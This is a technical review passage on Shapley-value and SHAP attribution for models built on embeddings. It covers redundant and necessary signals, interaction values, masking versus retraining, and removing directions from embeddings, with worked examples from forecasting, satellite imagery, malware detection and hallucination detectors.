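However, the calendar players also contain traffic averages, which Kreusel and colleagues computed once from the full history and did not recompute when a coalition withheld some or all of it. A coalition with no past traffic could therefore still include average past traffic through the calendar covariate.

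For example, suppose a model forecasts the covariate's value, 500 vehicles, when it is available, and the overall average, 300, when it isn't. If the covariate is computed in advance, the calendar gets all 200 vehicles of credit and past traffic gets none. If the analyst instead recomputes the covariate for each coalition, it is available only when both the calendar and past traffic are present, so each gets 100.

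Kreusel and colleagues chose the first calculation because they wanted to know how far a model relies on the encoded profile instead of the past values themselves. It answers that question, but the 20–34% isn't the contribution of knowing the date. To measure that, an analyst could recompute the averages for each coalition or use an encoding that contains only calendar information, such as numbers from 0 to 23 for the hours. The same precaution applies to any input calculated from several sources before the model receives it.

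### Translating an embedding into concepts

For an image, the original inputs are pixels, and SHAP values for thousands of pixels may not answer the analyst's question. The analyst can instead attribute the model's output to named concepts, such as the size or position of an object.

De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues did this in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020), using an encoder that converts an image into a few latent features and a decoder that converts them back. For each coalition, they took the features in the coalition from the image being explained and the rest from a different image. They decoded this mixture into a new image and ran the original model on it.

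One test of the method used artificial images of simple shapes and a model that counted the white pixels in the top half of each image. The attributions correctly showed that the model's output depended on the shape's size and vertical position, and hardly at all on its type, rotation or horizontal position.

The method assumes that the model gives similar outputs for a decoded image and the original, which an analyst can check by comparing the two. It also assumes that each feature represents one concept. In a test on handwritten digits, the representation mixed stroke thickness with the size of the hole, and de Mijolla and colleagues acknowledge that such mixing can slightly corrupt the explanation.

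*Latent SHAP* (2022) works without a decoder. It requires only a one-way map from inputs to interpretable features, and it models the statistical relationship between them. But without a decoder, an analyst can't run the original model on a chosen combination of those features.

### PiCo explains a second classifier

In *PiCo*, She, Blake and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts in the embeddings of models that process satellite images. They chose seven physical properties of forests, including the water and chlorophyll in leaves, canopy height, and leaf area index (the area of leaves per unit of ground). Because field measurements are scarce, they simulated 21,000 satellite images from ten forest scenes with known properties.

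For each concept k, they fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the concept's value from the embedding. The weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector v_k. A real image with embedding e then gets the score

s_k = (v_kᵀe − μ_k) / σ_k

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of v_kᵀe over the training images for the task. Rotating the embedding does not change these scores, because the regression would rotate the concept vectors in the same way. The scores therefore avoid much of the arbitrariness of single dimensions.

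One task was to classify German forests by type and species. The original classifier gave each image the most common label among the training images with the nearest embeddings. To calculate SHAP values, She and colleagues fitted a second classifier of the same kind that received only the seven concept scores. They ran this classifier on all 128 coalitions of concepts, so the SHAP values explain its predictions rather than those of the original classifier.

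The second classifier kept 93–94% of the original accuracy when distinguishing broadleaf forest, conifers and cleared land, but only 70–83% when distinguishing species. The most important concept for recognising oak and beech was water content with embeddings from the OlmoEarth model, and chlorophyll with those from Prithvi-v2. These results describe the classifiers built on concept scores. She and her colleagues suggest that users could keep the original classifier for predictions and use the concepts to interpret them, but say that the explanations would then be approximate.

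Similar accuracy is weak evidence that an explanation of one classifier applies to the other. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of images. Even if they agree on every image, the original classifier may use one concept while the second uses another that nearly always varies with it in the data.

An analyst should first compare the two classifiers' probabilities image by image, including the images that the original gets wrong. Training the second classifier to reproduce the original's probabilities, instead of the true labels, would probably bring the two sets of probabilities closer. But to find out whether both classifiers depend on the same concepts, the analyst has to change the embedding and run the original head. If changing the score for water, and for each of the other concepts, shifts both classifiers' outputs by similar amounts, the SHAP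 values are a reasonable guide to the original.

Moving the embedding along v_k usually changes other scores too, because the concept vectors need not be at right angles to each other. The seven concept vectors form the columns of a matrix V. If they are linearly independent, the smallest move that changes only score k is in the direction of column k of V(VᵀV)⁻¹.

The analyst could also do without the second classifier. The seven scores determine one part of the embedding, and the rest could be an eighth player. The analyst could then combine parts from the explained image and background images and run the original head on all 256 coalitions. The credits would add up to the change in the original output, and the eighth player's credit would be how much of that change the named concepts leave out. As with other interventional calculations, the encoder might never produce some of the mixed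 embeddings.

Even if the two classifiers agree, a concept may have the wrong name. She and colleagues give some evidence for their names. On separately built simulations of real forests, the water and dry-matter scores from OlmoEarth and Prithvi-v2 correlated with the true values at 0.67 to 0.82. Removing the infrared bands largely eliminated this sensitivity. As they expected, it also reduced R², the share of variance explained, by 19–21% for estimates of dry vegetation and bare ground, but by only 6–11% for green vegetation.

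Leaf area index was less reliable. Spruce forests usually have a higher leaf area index than pine forests, but spruce had the lowest score of the five conifer groups in both models. In the simulations, more leaves meant more reflected near-infrared light, but real spruce reflected the least of the five groups (17.9%, compared with 23–25% for the others), possibly because dense spruce crowns shade themselves. Leaf area index received 27% of the credit for recognising spruce with OlmoEarth, but some or all of that credit may belong to low near-infrared reflectance.

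## What attribution shows about redundant signals

A Shapley value can't establish that a signal is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing once the others are present, because very different relationships between two signals can lead to the same split of credit. In each of these games, the output is 0 with neither signal and 1 with both:

| Game | Output with A alone | Output with B alone | Shapley values of A and B | Leave-one-out effect of each |
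|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal suffices | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| Each signal adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The output needs both signals | 0 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |

An analyst can't tell from a 50/50 SHAP split alone whether either of two signals is enough to produce the output or both are needed. The leave-one-out effect, which is the drop in output when one signal is removed and the other is kept, differs between these cases. There is no drop if either signal is enough, because each is redundant given the other, but the whole output is lost if both are needed.

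With two players, the Shapley value is the average of what a signal adds alone and what it adds last:

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

A Shapley value averages a signal's effect over the orders in which the signals can be added. With two signals, that average is 1/2 if a signal adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second (either suffices), 1/2 in both positions (their effects simply add), or 0 when first and 1 when second (both are needed). *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the "either suffices" game, with two identical models as the players, to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. Kumar and colleagues describe the opposite game, in which a model's head multiplies d independent inputs that each average zero. The expected output is zero until every input is present, so each input gets 1/d of the output, even if one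 is far larger than the rest.

The problem remains with more signals. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are present. If adding a signal can never lower v, a Shapley value of zero means that all the signal's marginal contributions are zero, so it is redundant. But when v is a model's output, positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two signals is present and 0 otherwise. Each signal raises the output by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second, so both get a Shapley value of zero, although removing either one from the pair changes the output.

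An analyst who calculates group Shapley values exactly can also report leave-one-out effects without running the model again. For the hip-fracture model, the coalitions already include the full set of five blocks and the five sets that each lack one block. Subtracting the value of each four-block set from the value of the full set gives the effect of the missing block. These effects apply to the existing head and the chosen replacement values, not to a model retrained without the block.

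### Two copies of one signal

Suppose two signals are exact copies, such as one sensor's reading that reaches the head through two channels. Linear heads with the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) make identical predictions on all real data. For an example in which both copies are 1 above their mean, the SHAP values are:

| Weights | Change in output | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
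|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Interventional SHAP multiplies each weight by a deviation of 1, so its values equal the weights. These values accurately describe how each head uses the two channels, but a value of 1 or 2 doesn't mean that a channel carries information the other lacks. Conditional SHAP treats all three heads as the "either suffices" game, because knowing one copy reveals the other.

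SHAP can also split credit equally between two independent signals. If the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and both signals are again 1 above their mean, both versions of SHAP give each signal 1/2. A perfectly redundant pair gets the same credits in this example, so an equal split isn't evidence of copying. Plotting one signal against the other would distinguish the two cases.

All three heads fit the data equally well, so something other than prediction error must determine which one training produces. A ridge penalty, the sum of squared weights, is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), 1 for (1, 0) and 5 for (2, −1), so it selects the equal split. A lasso penalty, the sum of absolute weights, is 3 for (2, −1) and 1 for every split without a negative weight, so it rules out (2, −1) but doesn't distinguish among the others. Which of those training produces depends on the fitting algorithm. An algorithm that starts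 from zero and updates one weight at a time puts all the weight on the copy it updates first.

Without a penalty, the final weights depend on the starting weights. Because the inputs are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays constant. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and training that starts at (1.5, −1.5) ends at (2, −1).

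In an embedding, the penalty also makes the split of credit depend on each copy's scale and width. If one copy's values are ten times larger, that copy gets about 99% of the interventional credit under a light ridge penalty, because the head can produce the same output from it with smaller weights. If one block holds the signal in a single dimension and another repeats it in nine, ridge gives all ten dimensions equal weights, so the wider block gets 90% of the credit. The group Shapley value doesn't correct this, because the head does take 90% of the signal from that block. Either block could still completely replace the other if the head were refit.

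### Exact copies in a malware detector

Tree ensembles have no such weights, but training still selects one copy whenever it splits on a duplicated feature. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018, a dataset that describes Windows programs by their bytes, text strings, headers and imported functions. Their detectors, tree ensembles built with LightGBM and XGBoost, both had an AUC of 0.990.

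One test paired each of 20 features with a single copy. With LightGBM, the total attribution of the originals fell 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06, while the copies received 2.26. A larger test added up to 100 copies per feature group. The originals lost an average of 44.6% of their attribution with LightGBM and 37.9% with XGBoost, and accuracy did not change. The XGBoost results were erratic, with some groups losing more than 80% of their attribution and others briefly gaining some.

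Mohseni and colleagues interpret these results as support for a theorem about conditional SHAP. If a model uses only one of m features that all carry exactly the same information, conditional SHAP gives each of them 1/m of the credit. The 49.5% loss fits this well for m = 2. But a feature with 100 copies should keep only about 1% of its credit, and LightGBM's losses levelled off at 40–50%. The paper attributes this to the trees splitting on only a few of the copies.

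That explanation is about training, not the definition of SHAP. The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but a tree can't split on a copy that didn't exist during training, so the researchers presumably refitted the detectors after adding the copies. If so, the experiment is better evidence about how the two programs divide their reliance among copies than about conditional SHAP.

A feature is fully redundant once it has an exact copy. Yet the originals in a group could keep half their SHAP credit, lose most of it or gain some, so no particular level of credit shows that a feature is redundant.

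### Should copies share the credit?

Kumar and colleagues object that with conditional SHAP, adding a copy of one signal also changes the credit given to other signals. The effect is easy to calculate for the invented patient, whose risk of death the model predicts from the record and the vital signs. Suppose the vital signs reach the model through several identical feeds, and each feed counts as a separate player.

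| Number of identical feeds | Record | Each feed | All feeds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 2 | 26.7 points | 11.7 points | 23.3 points |
| 4 | 24 points | 6.5 points | 26 points |

The record adds 40 points if it enters before every feed and 20 points otherwise. With more feeds, it is less likely to enter first, so its average contribution falls. Four feeds are enough for the vital signs to get more total attribution than the record, even though the information and the predictions are the same.

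The analyst can also shift the credits without changing the data. A head that takes the record and two identical feeds gives the same predictions as one that uses a single feed twice, but counting the feeds as two players instead of one changes the credits. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of one model in which a sensitive feature is perfectly correlated with a non-sensitive one. The audits would produce different numbers if only one of them counted the non-sensitive feature as a player.

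*What makes you unique?* (2021) uses Shapley values to measure how much each variable helps to single out a person in a dataset. Its example of redundant variables is an email address and a mobile number, which nearly always identify the same person. Adding an exact copy of a variable lowers the original's score, but neither score falls to zero unless the variable is constant.

One reply is that an equal split fairly describes interchangeable contributors. This reply rests on the symmetry axiom, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) applies to features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes the underlying idea of fairness, in which each player demands what it adds on joining. Two identical feeds would each add the same amount if they joined at the same point, so there is no reason to credit one more than the other.

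Kumar and colleagues accept that copies should have equal values. The reply therefore answers the complaint that a redundant feed gets any credit, but it doesn't explain why the record should lose 3.3 points when somebody duplicates the vital signs. Treating all the feeds as one player restores the original 30 and 20 points, but the analyst must already know that the feeds are copies, which is what a claim of redundancy is supposed to establish.

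If one copy derives from the other, the analyst could instead give all the credit to the source. *Asymmetric Shapley values* does this by averaging only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. The derived copy then receives no credit and doesn't change the other credits. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for this causal knowledge a significant limitation.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, reject the equal split, arguing that when two features carry the same information, their explanations should converge instead of redistributing the credit. When they duplicated one axis of a motion sensor, SHAP gave 0.33 to the original and 0.31 to the copy, which they count as a failure. They favour MCIR, a method that merges the copies, but its stability score in their benchmark is perfect by construction. They acknowledge that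 an explanation that never changes would also get a perfect score but would be useless.

Whether to score the two copies separately or together depends on what the scores are for. An engineer needs separate scores to learn which channel could corrupt a prediction, but one score for both to learn how much the model depends on motion data.

*Feature Importance* (2023) questions the axioms behind Shapley values, including whether importance should depend on every possible submodel or add up to a fixed total. It also notes that correlation distorts leave-one-out scores as well as Shapley values. With two copies of a signal, both leave-one-out effects can be zero even though removing both copies loses the signal. An analyst who finds several signals with zero effect can drop one, but should then recalculate the effects before dropping another.

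### What interaction values add

Shapley interaction values recover some of the information that averaging discards. For two signals, the interaction is

I_AB = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

The interaction between A and B is what A adds when B is present minus what A adds alone. It is −1 if either signal suffices, 0 if each adds half and 1 if the output needs both, so it distinguishes the three games, which Shapley values could not do. With only two signals, adding half the interaction to a signal's Shapley value gives its leave-one-out effect.

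With n signals, the interaction averages the same difference over every coalition S that contains neither A nor B:

I_AB = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {A, B}) − v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {B}) + v(S) ]

Because of this averaging, the interactions between pairs no longer determine the leave-one-out effects in general.

If two signals both raise the output, a negative interaction suggests that they overlap, because each adds less when the other is present. If both lower the output, overlap produces a positive interaction instead. For example, if the output is 1 with neither signal and 0 with either or both, the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. An analyst should therefore compare the sign of the interaction with the direction of the signals' own effects.

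A negative interaction can also mean that one signal has switched off the effect of another. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) illustrates this with two independent signals, each high half the time. An OR head outputs 1 if at least one is high, and an AND head outputs 1 only if both are.

| | OR head, A and B both high | AND head, A high and B low |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither signal known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
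| Output with A alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect of A | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| SHAP value of A | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| SHAP value of B | 0.125 | −0.375 |

With the OR head, A is redundant for this example because B produces the output without it. With the AND head, A is gated, meaning that an unmet condition on another feature blocks its usual effect. A's SHAP value, interaction and leave-one-out effect are the same for both heads. B's SHAP value differs because B raises the OR head's output and lowers the AND head's.

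The AND head also shows why a signal can have a leave-one-out effect of zero for one example without being redundant across the dataset. Whenever B is high, changing A from high to low changes the output from 1 to 0.

Oh's method turns this difference into a rule. For each feature, it measures the effect of adding the feature to a background example, of removing it from the explained example, and of all the other features without it. If the feature has less effect in the explained example than alone, the method checks whether the other features can reproduce at least half of the lost effect. The feature is labeled redundant if they can and gated if they can't. Other labels cover features whose effect stays the same, grows, reverses or is negligible.

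To find out how much of this SHAP already reveals, Oh explained random forests that predict medical charges, wine quality, house prices and bike rentals. The method gave a confident "redundant" or "gated" label in 170 cases. Oh then trained a classifier to guess the label from SHAP results:

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the more common label) | 0.506 |
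| The feature's SHAP value | 0.594 |
| The same, plus its main effect and interaction values | 0.659 |
| The same, plus the summed SHAP values of all other features | 0.965 |

As in the OR and AND example, the other features' attributions help because they show whether those features push the output in the same direction as the feature in question, and so could replace it, or in the opposite direction.

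The 0.965 shows that a full set of SHAP results contains nearly everything needed to reproduce Oh's labeling rule, which uses the effect of the other features. It doesn't validate the labels, because that rule produced them. Tests on artificial functions with known answers are a better check. In these tests, the method correctly identified 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones. Labels based on the feature's own effect and its interaction value never distinguished the two.

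The labels describe the model's behaviour, not the information in the data. When one feature was a near copy of another, XGBoost relied mainly on one of them, and Oh's method labelled the other inactive in 72% of cases. Like the unused copy under the weights (1, 0), that feature was redundant in the data but affected the output too little to reveal the redundancy.

Negative interactions can also come from the output scale. Suppose two unrelated signals each add 2 to the log-odds of an event, starting from 0. The probability is 50% with neither signal, 88% with either one and 98% with both. The first signal adds 38 percentage points and the second adds only 10, so the interaction is −28 points even though the signals share no information. The interaction is zero on the log-odds scale, but the same increase in log-odds raises a probability less when it is already close to 100%.

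An interaction of zero doesn't rule out overlap either. Interventional SHAP gives zero interaction for every linear head, even one whose inputs are exact copies of each other. Overlap can also be missed in performance games. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) compares two artificial datasets. Here v(S) is the share of the outcome's variance that the best possible predictor can explain from the features in S. In one dataset, the outcome is the sum of two independent features. In the other, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and the outcome also includes √6 times their product.

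In both datasets, each feature explains half the variance alone and the two together explain all of it. Each coalition therefore has the same value in both datasets, so no calculation based only on those values can distinguish them, including Shapley values, interactions and leave-one-out effects. In the dataset with correlated features, the overlap reduces what the pair can explain, but the product term raises it by the same amount.

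König and colleagues prove that the interaction in this game equals

gain from joint effects − loss from dependence

The gain is the variance that no sum of separate functions of the two features can explain. The loss reflects what the separate functions share. By this formula, both terms are about 26% of the outcome's variance in the dataset with correlated features, and both are zero in the other dataset. The loss can be negative because some kinds of dependence make the features more useful together.

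The analyst estimates the terms separately by fitting an additional model that allows no interactions between the two features, or between the two blocks if the signals are blocks. In König and colleagues' house price example, longitude and latitude have limited value alone but predict well with the other features. Proximity to the ocean is useful alone, but longitude and latitude can largely replace it because together they give the exact location.

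## What attribution shows about necessary signals

A signal can be necessary to the trained model or to the task itself. It is necessary to the task if no model trained without it could match the original. Take the earlier example of a sensor's reading that reaches a linear head through two identical channels, with all the weight on the first. Suppose the reading has variance 1 and equals the outcome. If an analyst replaces the first channel with its mean, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, the same as with no information. The first channel is therefore necessary to this head but not to the task, because a head retrained without it puts the weight on the second channel and has no error.

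An engineer planning for a sensor failure needs to know how the trained model would perform without that sensor. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a test could retrain its model without the test results, so it needs to know how well the retrained model would do.

### Masking and retraining

To test the trained model, the analyst measures its error on held-out examples, replaces the signal's whole block with values from other examples, and measures the error again. The increase in error is the signal's leave-one-out effect on performance.

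Shuffling a signal between examples can exaggerate its importance. In the two-channel example, shuffling the first channel raises the error to 2, which is higher than with no information, because the head now uses another example's reading. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case. Its model subtracts one of two identical inputs from the other, so it always predicts zero, and its squared error is 1. Neither input is related to the outcome, but shuffling one raises the error to 3 because the two inputs no longer match, which never happens in real data.

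Conditional permutation avoids such pairs. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines it as keeping the same model but drawing a feature's replacement values from its distribution given the other features. In both examples above, the other copy determines the replacement exactly, so the error doesn't change. Like conditional SHAP, the method requires a conditional distribution that nobody knows for a real embedding.

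The retraining test removes a signal, repeats the training procedure and compares the new model with the original on held-out data. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed the test for single features under the name leave-one-covariate-out. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for these tests, uses the name leave-one-group-out when a whole block of features is removed. The test requires an extra training run for every signal tested.

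Ordinary shuffling of any input that a fixed model uses will raise the model's loss, even if the task doesn't need that input. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) argues that the same holds for any change to such an input, so only full retraining is guaranteed to give unneeded features zero importance. This general claim is too strong, since conditional permutation gave the right answer for the two channels. In a simulation in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), conditional replacement and two kinds of retraining ranked the features in the same order.

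Retraining without a signal can also mislead. Two training runs differ by chance, so a small loss of accuracy may be unrelated to the missing signal unless it recurs over several runs. The learning algorithm may also be too weak to use the signal or its substitutes. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the test's result approaches the feature's true added value if both models approach the best possible predictors, a condition that is hard to verify.

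With embeddings, the analyst also has to decide how much of the model to retrain. Retraining only the head takes little compute, but if the encoders were trained together, the remaining ones may have learned to leave out information that the removed block supplied. A retrained head could then do badly without the vital signs, even though retraining the whole model would recover the same information from the patient record.

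The masking test is more conclusive when performance doesn't drop. If a model does just as well with a block masked, the masked model already works without the signal, so a good training procedure should be able to match it. If performance drops a lot, a model retrained without the signal might still do as well as the original. It therefore makes sense to mask every block first and retrain only for those whose masking hurts performance.

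A signal may carry information even when masking it doesn't hurt the model's performance, because the model may have failed to use it. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which one feature determines the average outcome and another determines how widely outcomes vary around it. A model that minimises squared error can ignore the second feature and still be optimal, but that feature would be useful to someone who needed to know how uncertain each prediction was.

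### High credit for a signal that adds nothing

*MinShap* illustrates the gap between credit and necessity with three features in a chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y. X₁ has variance 1, and each later variable is the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1. The value of a set of features is the amount of Y's variance that it explains. This is 1 for X₁ alone, 2 for X₂ with or without X₁, and 3 for any set that includes X₃. The contributions in each order of entry are:

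| Order of entry | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

X₂ receives 28% of the credit, although neither X₁ nor X₂ adds anything once X₃ is known. Both get credit only from the orderings in which they enter before X₃.

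The paper's remedy is to take the minimum contribution instead of the average, as in the last row. Only X₃ has a minimum above zero, so only X₃ counts as non-redundant. For this to work in general, the value function must satisfy a condition called null monotonicity:

if j adds nothing to S, then j adds nothing to any larger set T that contains S

If no contribution is negative, the condition guarantees that a feature's minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others combined. With exact values, the minimum therefore identifies the same features as the leave-one-out effect, which is much easier to calculate. The minimum has an advantage when contributions are estimated, because the estimates are noisy and a useless feature is less likely to pass a test in many orders than in one.

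The paper tests this on four artificial problems with 20 features each, using 3,000 examples, 50 random orders and 100 repetitions. It measures stability as the average overlap between the features selected in different repetitions. With XGBoost, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and 0.67 to 0.74 for leave-one-covariate-out, which also selected too many irrelevant features. Running leave-one-covariate-out on repeated half-samples and keeping only the features it selected at least 80% of the time raised its overlap to between 0.72 and 1.00. This took longer than MinShap, but it shows that much of the original difference came from relying on a single noisy comparison.

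Results on California house prices suggest some caution about dropping every feature that MinShap rejects. With a random forest, MinShap kept three of the eight features and had a mean squared error of 0.346, about 8% higher than the 0.320 for leave-one-covariate-out, which kept seven. Either MinShap missed a useful feature, or it rejected several that could replace one another, so that any one could be dropped but not all of them. With XGBoost, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.328 and 0.326.

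MinShap trains a new model for each set of features, so its results concern retrained models. To save time, the paper suggests running the original model with each missing feature set to its mean, but this tests the original model instead of retrained ones.

### Signals that are useless alone

Null monotonicity fails for an exclusive-or pair. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them is heads. As in the earlier game where the output requires both signals, each coin adds nothing when it enters first and all the predictive power when it enters last. Each coin's minimum contribution is zero, so MinShap would classify both as redundant, even though the outcome can't be predicted better than chance if either is missing.

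The paper rules out this case by assuming that variables are independent only when the causal structure requires it, not because effects cancel exactly. This assumption may be harmless, since real data rarely contain a perfect exclusive-or. But the paper also assumes that the outcome does not cause any of the features, and many prediction problems violate this.

Suppose a model estimates the level of a speaker's voice from two microphones. The first records the voice plus background noise, and the second records only the noise. Voice and noise are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The second microphone is useless alone, but subtracting its signal from the first recovers the voice exactly.

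| Signal | Adds when first | Adds when last | Shapley value | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either coin in the exclusive-or pair | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Microphone with voice and noise | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Microphone with noise only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

MinShap would reject the noise microphone, but without it the model can explain only half the variance. The voice, which is the outcome, causes the first recording, which is a feature. Diseases also cause symptoms, and gestures cause the readings of a wearable sensor. *MinShap* calls its assumption standard in machine learning because a model computes the response from the features, but the order of computation doesn't determine what causes what in the world.

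The paper also proposes applying MinShap to the parts of a learned representation, with the model's average output as the value function, but leaves testing this to future work. A head that multiplies two blocks would violate null monotonicity, since each block adds nothing until the other is present. With only a few blocks, the leave-one-out effect is safer because it does not depend on null monotonicity.

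### Low credit for a signal the model needs

A block's summed SHAP can be zero even if the output depends on it. Suppose the record's block has dimensions x₁ and x₂, the vital signs have one dimension y, and the head outputs

3x₁x₂y − 2x₁

For the example (1, 1, 1) and a background of zeros, the output is 1. The first term gives each of the three dimensions a credit of 1, and the second gives x₁ a credit of −2. The SHAP values are therefore −1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 1 for y. The record's two values sum to 0, so summed SHAP attributes the entire output to the vital signs. Yet replacing the record with background values lowers the output from 1 to 0.

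In a linear head, such a cancellation would reflect the block's true effect, but the three-way product makes it misleading here. The record's group Shapley value of −0.5 shows that the record matters, but neither score gives the effect of removing it.

Averaging over examples can hide a necessary signal even with a linear head. Suppose a model flags patients whose predicted risk is above 50%. In a group of 1,000, ten are having a rare drug reaction. A blood test raises the predicted risk of those ten from 5% to 85% and doesn't affect anyone else's. Blood pressure changes everyone's predicted risk by 2 percentage points but never moves it across the 50% line.

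| Signal | Mean absolute SHAP | Reactions caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 2 points | 10 of 10 |
| Blood test | 0.8 points | 0 of 10 |

Blood pressure ranks well above the blood test, although removing blood pressure would not change any decision. Measuring accuracy instead of credit does not necessarily solve this problem. If the model is otherwise always right, removing the blood test lowers accuracy from 100% to 99%, which an analyst might dismiss as noise. The analyst has to measure the effect of removal separately for the cases that the signal is supposed to catch.

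### Removing a direction from an embedding

Deleting a block removes a signal only if no other block carries the same information. If an encoder mixes its inputs, a signal may shift thousands of coordinates slightly. Deleting even most of them leaves the shift visible in the rest.

The alternative is to remove a direction. If u is a vector of length 1, the analyst replaces each embedding x with

x′ = x − (uᵀx)u

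This sets the embedding's component along u to zero and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. Rotating the embedding and u together doesn't affect the result.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, applied this to hallucination detectors. They took the internal activations of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the last word fragment of each text, which gave vectors of 3,584 to 4,096 numbers. The texts came from three datasets with factual and hallucinated answers. The direction they removed was the mean shift, the difference between the average vector for hallucinated answers and the average for factual ones. They estimated it from training data only, then tested logistic regressions on held-out examples:

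| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| All directions | 0.928 |
| Mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions except the mean shift | 0.499 |

Removing one direction out of about 4,000 reduced detection to chance, but a classifier given only 100 randomly chosen coordinates still had an AUC of 0.840. Only four coordinates ranked among the 20 most useful in all five training splits. A SHAP ranking of coordinates would therefore be a poor guide to what the detector needs.

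Lee and colleagues conclude that the mean shift is necessary, but for a linear classifier the collapse is guaranteed. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average vector. Removing the mean shift makes the averages equal, and *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) notes that with two classes it is the only single direction whose removal does this. The same collapse would occur for any two classes with different averages, even if the mean shift alone gave an AUC of 0.55. Its actual AUC of 0.834 is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that one direction would do so well.

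The theorem covers both fixed and retrained linear classifiers, but not nonlinear ones. For example, if one class lies at −1 and +1 and the other at 0, the averages are equal and a linear classifier fails, but a small network can separate the classes perfectly. In this study, a small network given the full vectors did no better than logistic regression. This result makes a large nonlinear signal less likely, but the comparison doesn't test what remains after the mean shift is removed.

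The other directions resemble the noise microphone. On their own, they are useless to a linear classifier, but adding them to the mean-shift direction raises the AUC from 0.834 to 0.928, and a stronger penalty on large weights raises it to 0.952. They probably help because they contain some of the same noise as the mean-shift direction, which lets the classifier subtract it. MinShap's minimum would be zero for these directions, although detection is worse without them.

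Even the necessary direction depends on the data. The mean shifts from two halves of one dataset, divided by question category, had a cosine similarity of about 0.85, but those from different datasets averaged 0.12. In a small trial with 817 answers a model had generated itself, the direction learned from prepared answers had an AUC of 0.477. The result therefore applies to detecting hallucinations in a particular kind of prepared text.

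Removing the mean shift also doesn't show which source of information the detector needs, because the mean shift is defined using the outcome. To test whether the detector needs a signal, the analyst should remove the directions that predict that signal. LEACE does this by making the smallest change to the embedding that removes its linear correlation with the signal. The analyst can then run the original head, or retrain it, and measure how much performance drops.

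Removing a signal from an embedding removes more than the signal's unique contribution. For example, removing age from a medical embedding also removes the part of frailty that correlates with age, so a loss of accuracy could come from either. Removing random directions as a control shows how much damage to expect from the editing itself. A nonlinear head might still recover the removed signal, so unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the signal was unnecessary than it would be with a linear head.

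### Ranking features, then retraining

*Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings* (Cleveland and Bearman, 2026) combines a SHAP ranking with retraining. An XGBoost model classifies 1,799 sentences as about the past, present or future. The model's 101 inputs are counts of parts of speech, grammatical relations and phrases that refer to the future. These inputs have fixed meanings, unlike the dimensions of a learned embedding. The model classified 92% of 450 test sentences correctly.

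Past-tense verbs had the highest mean absolute SHAP value, more than twice that of base-form verbs, the second highest. Cleveland and Bearman note that such a ranking can't show whether a feature is necessary or whether removing it would reduce accuracy, so they retrained the model on the top-ranked features, adding more each time. Accuracy rose until the model had about 40 features and then levelled off.

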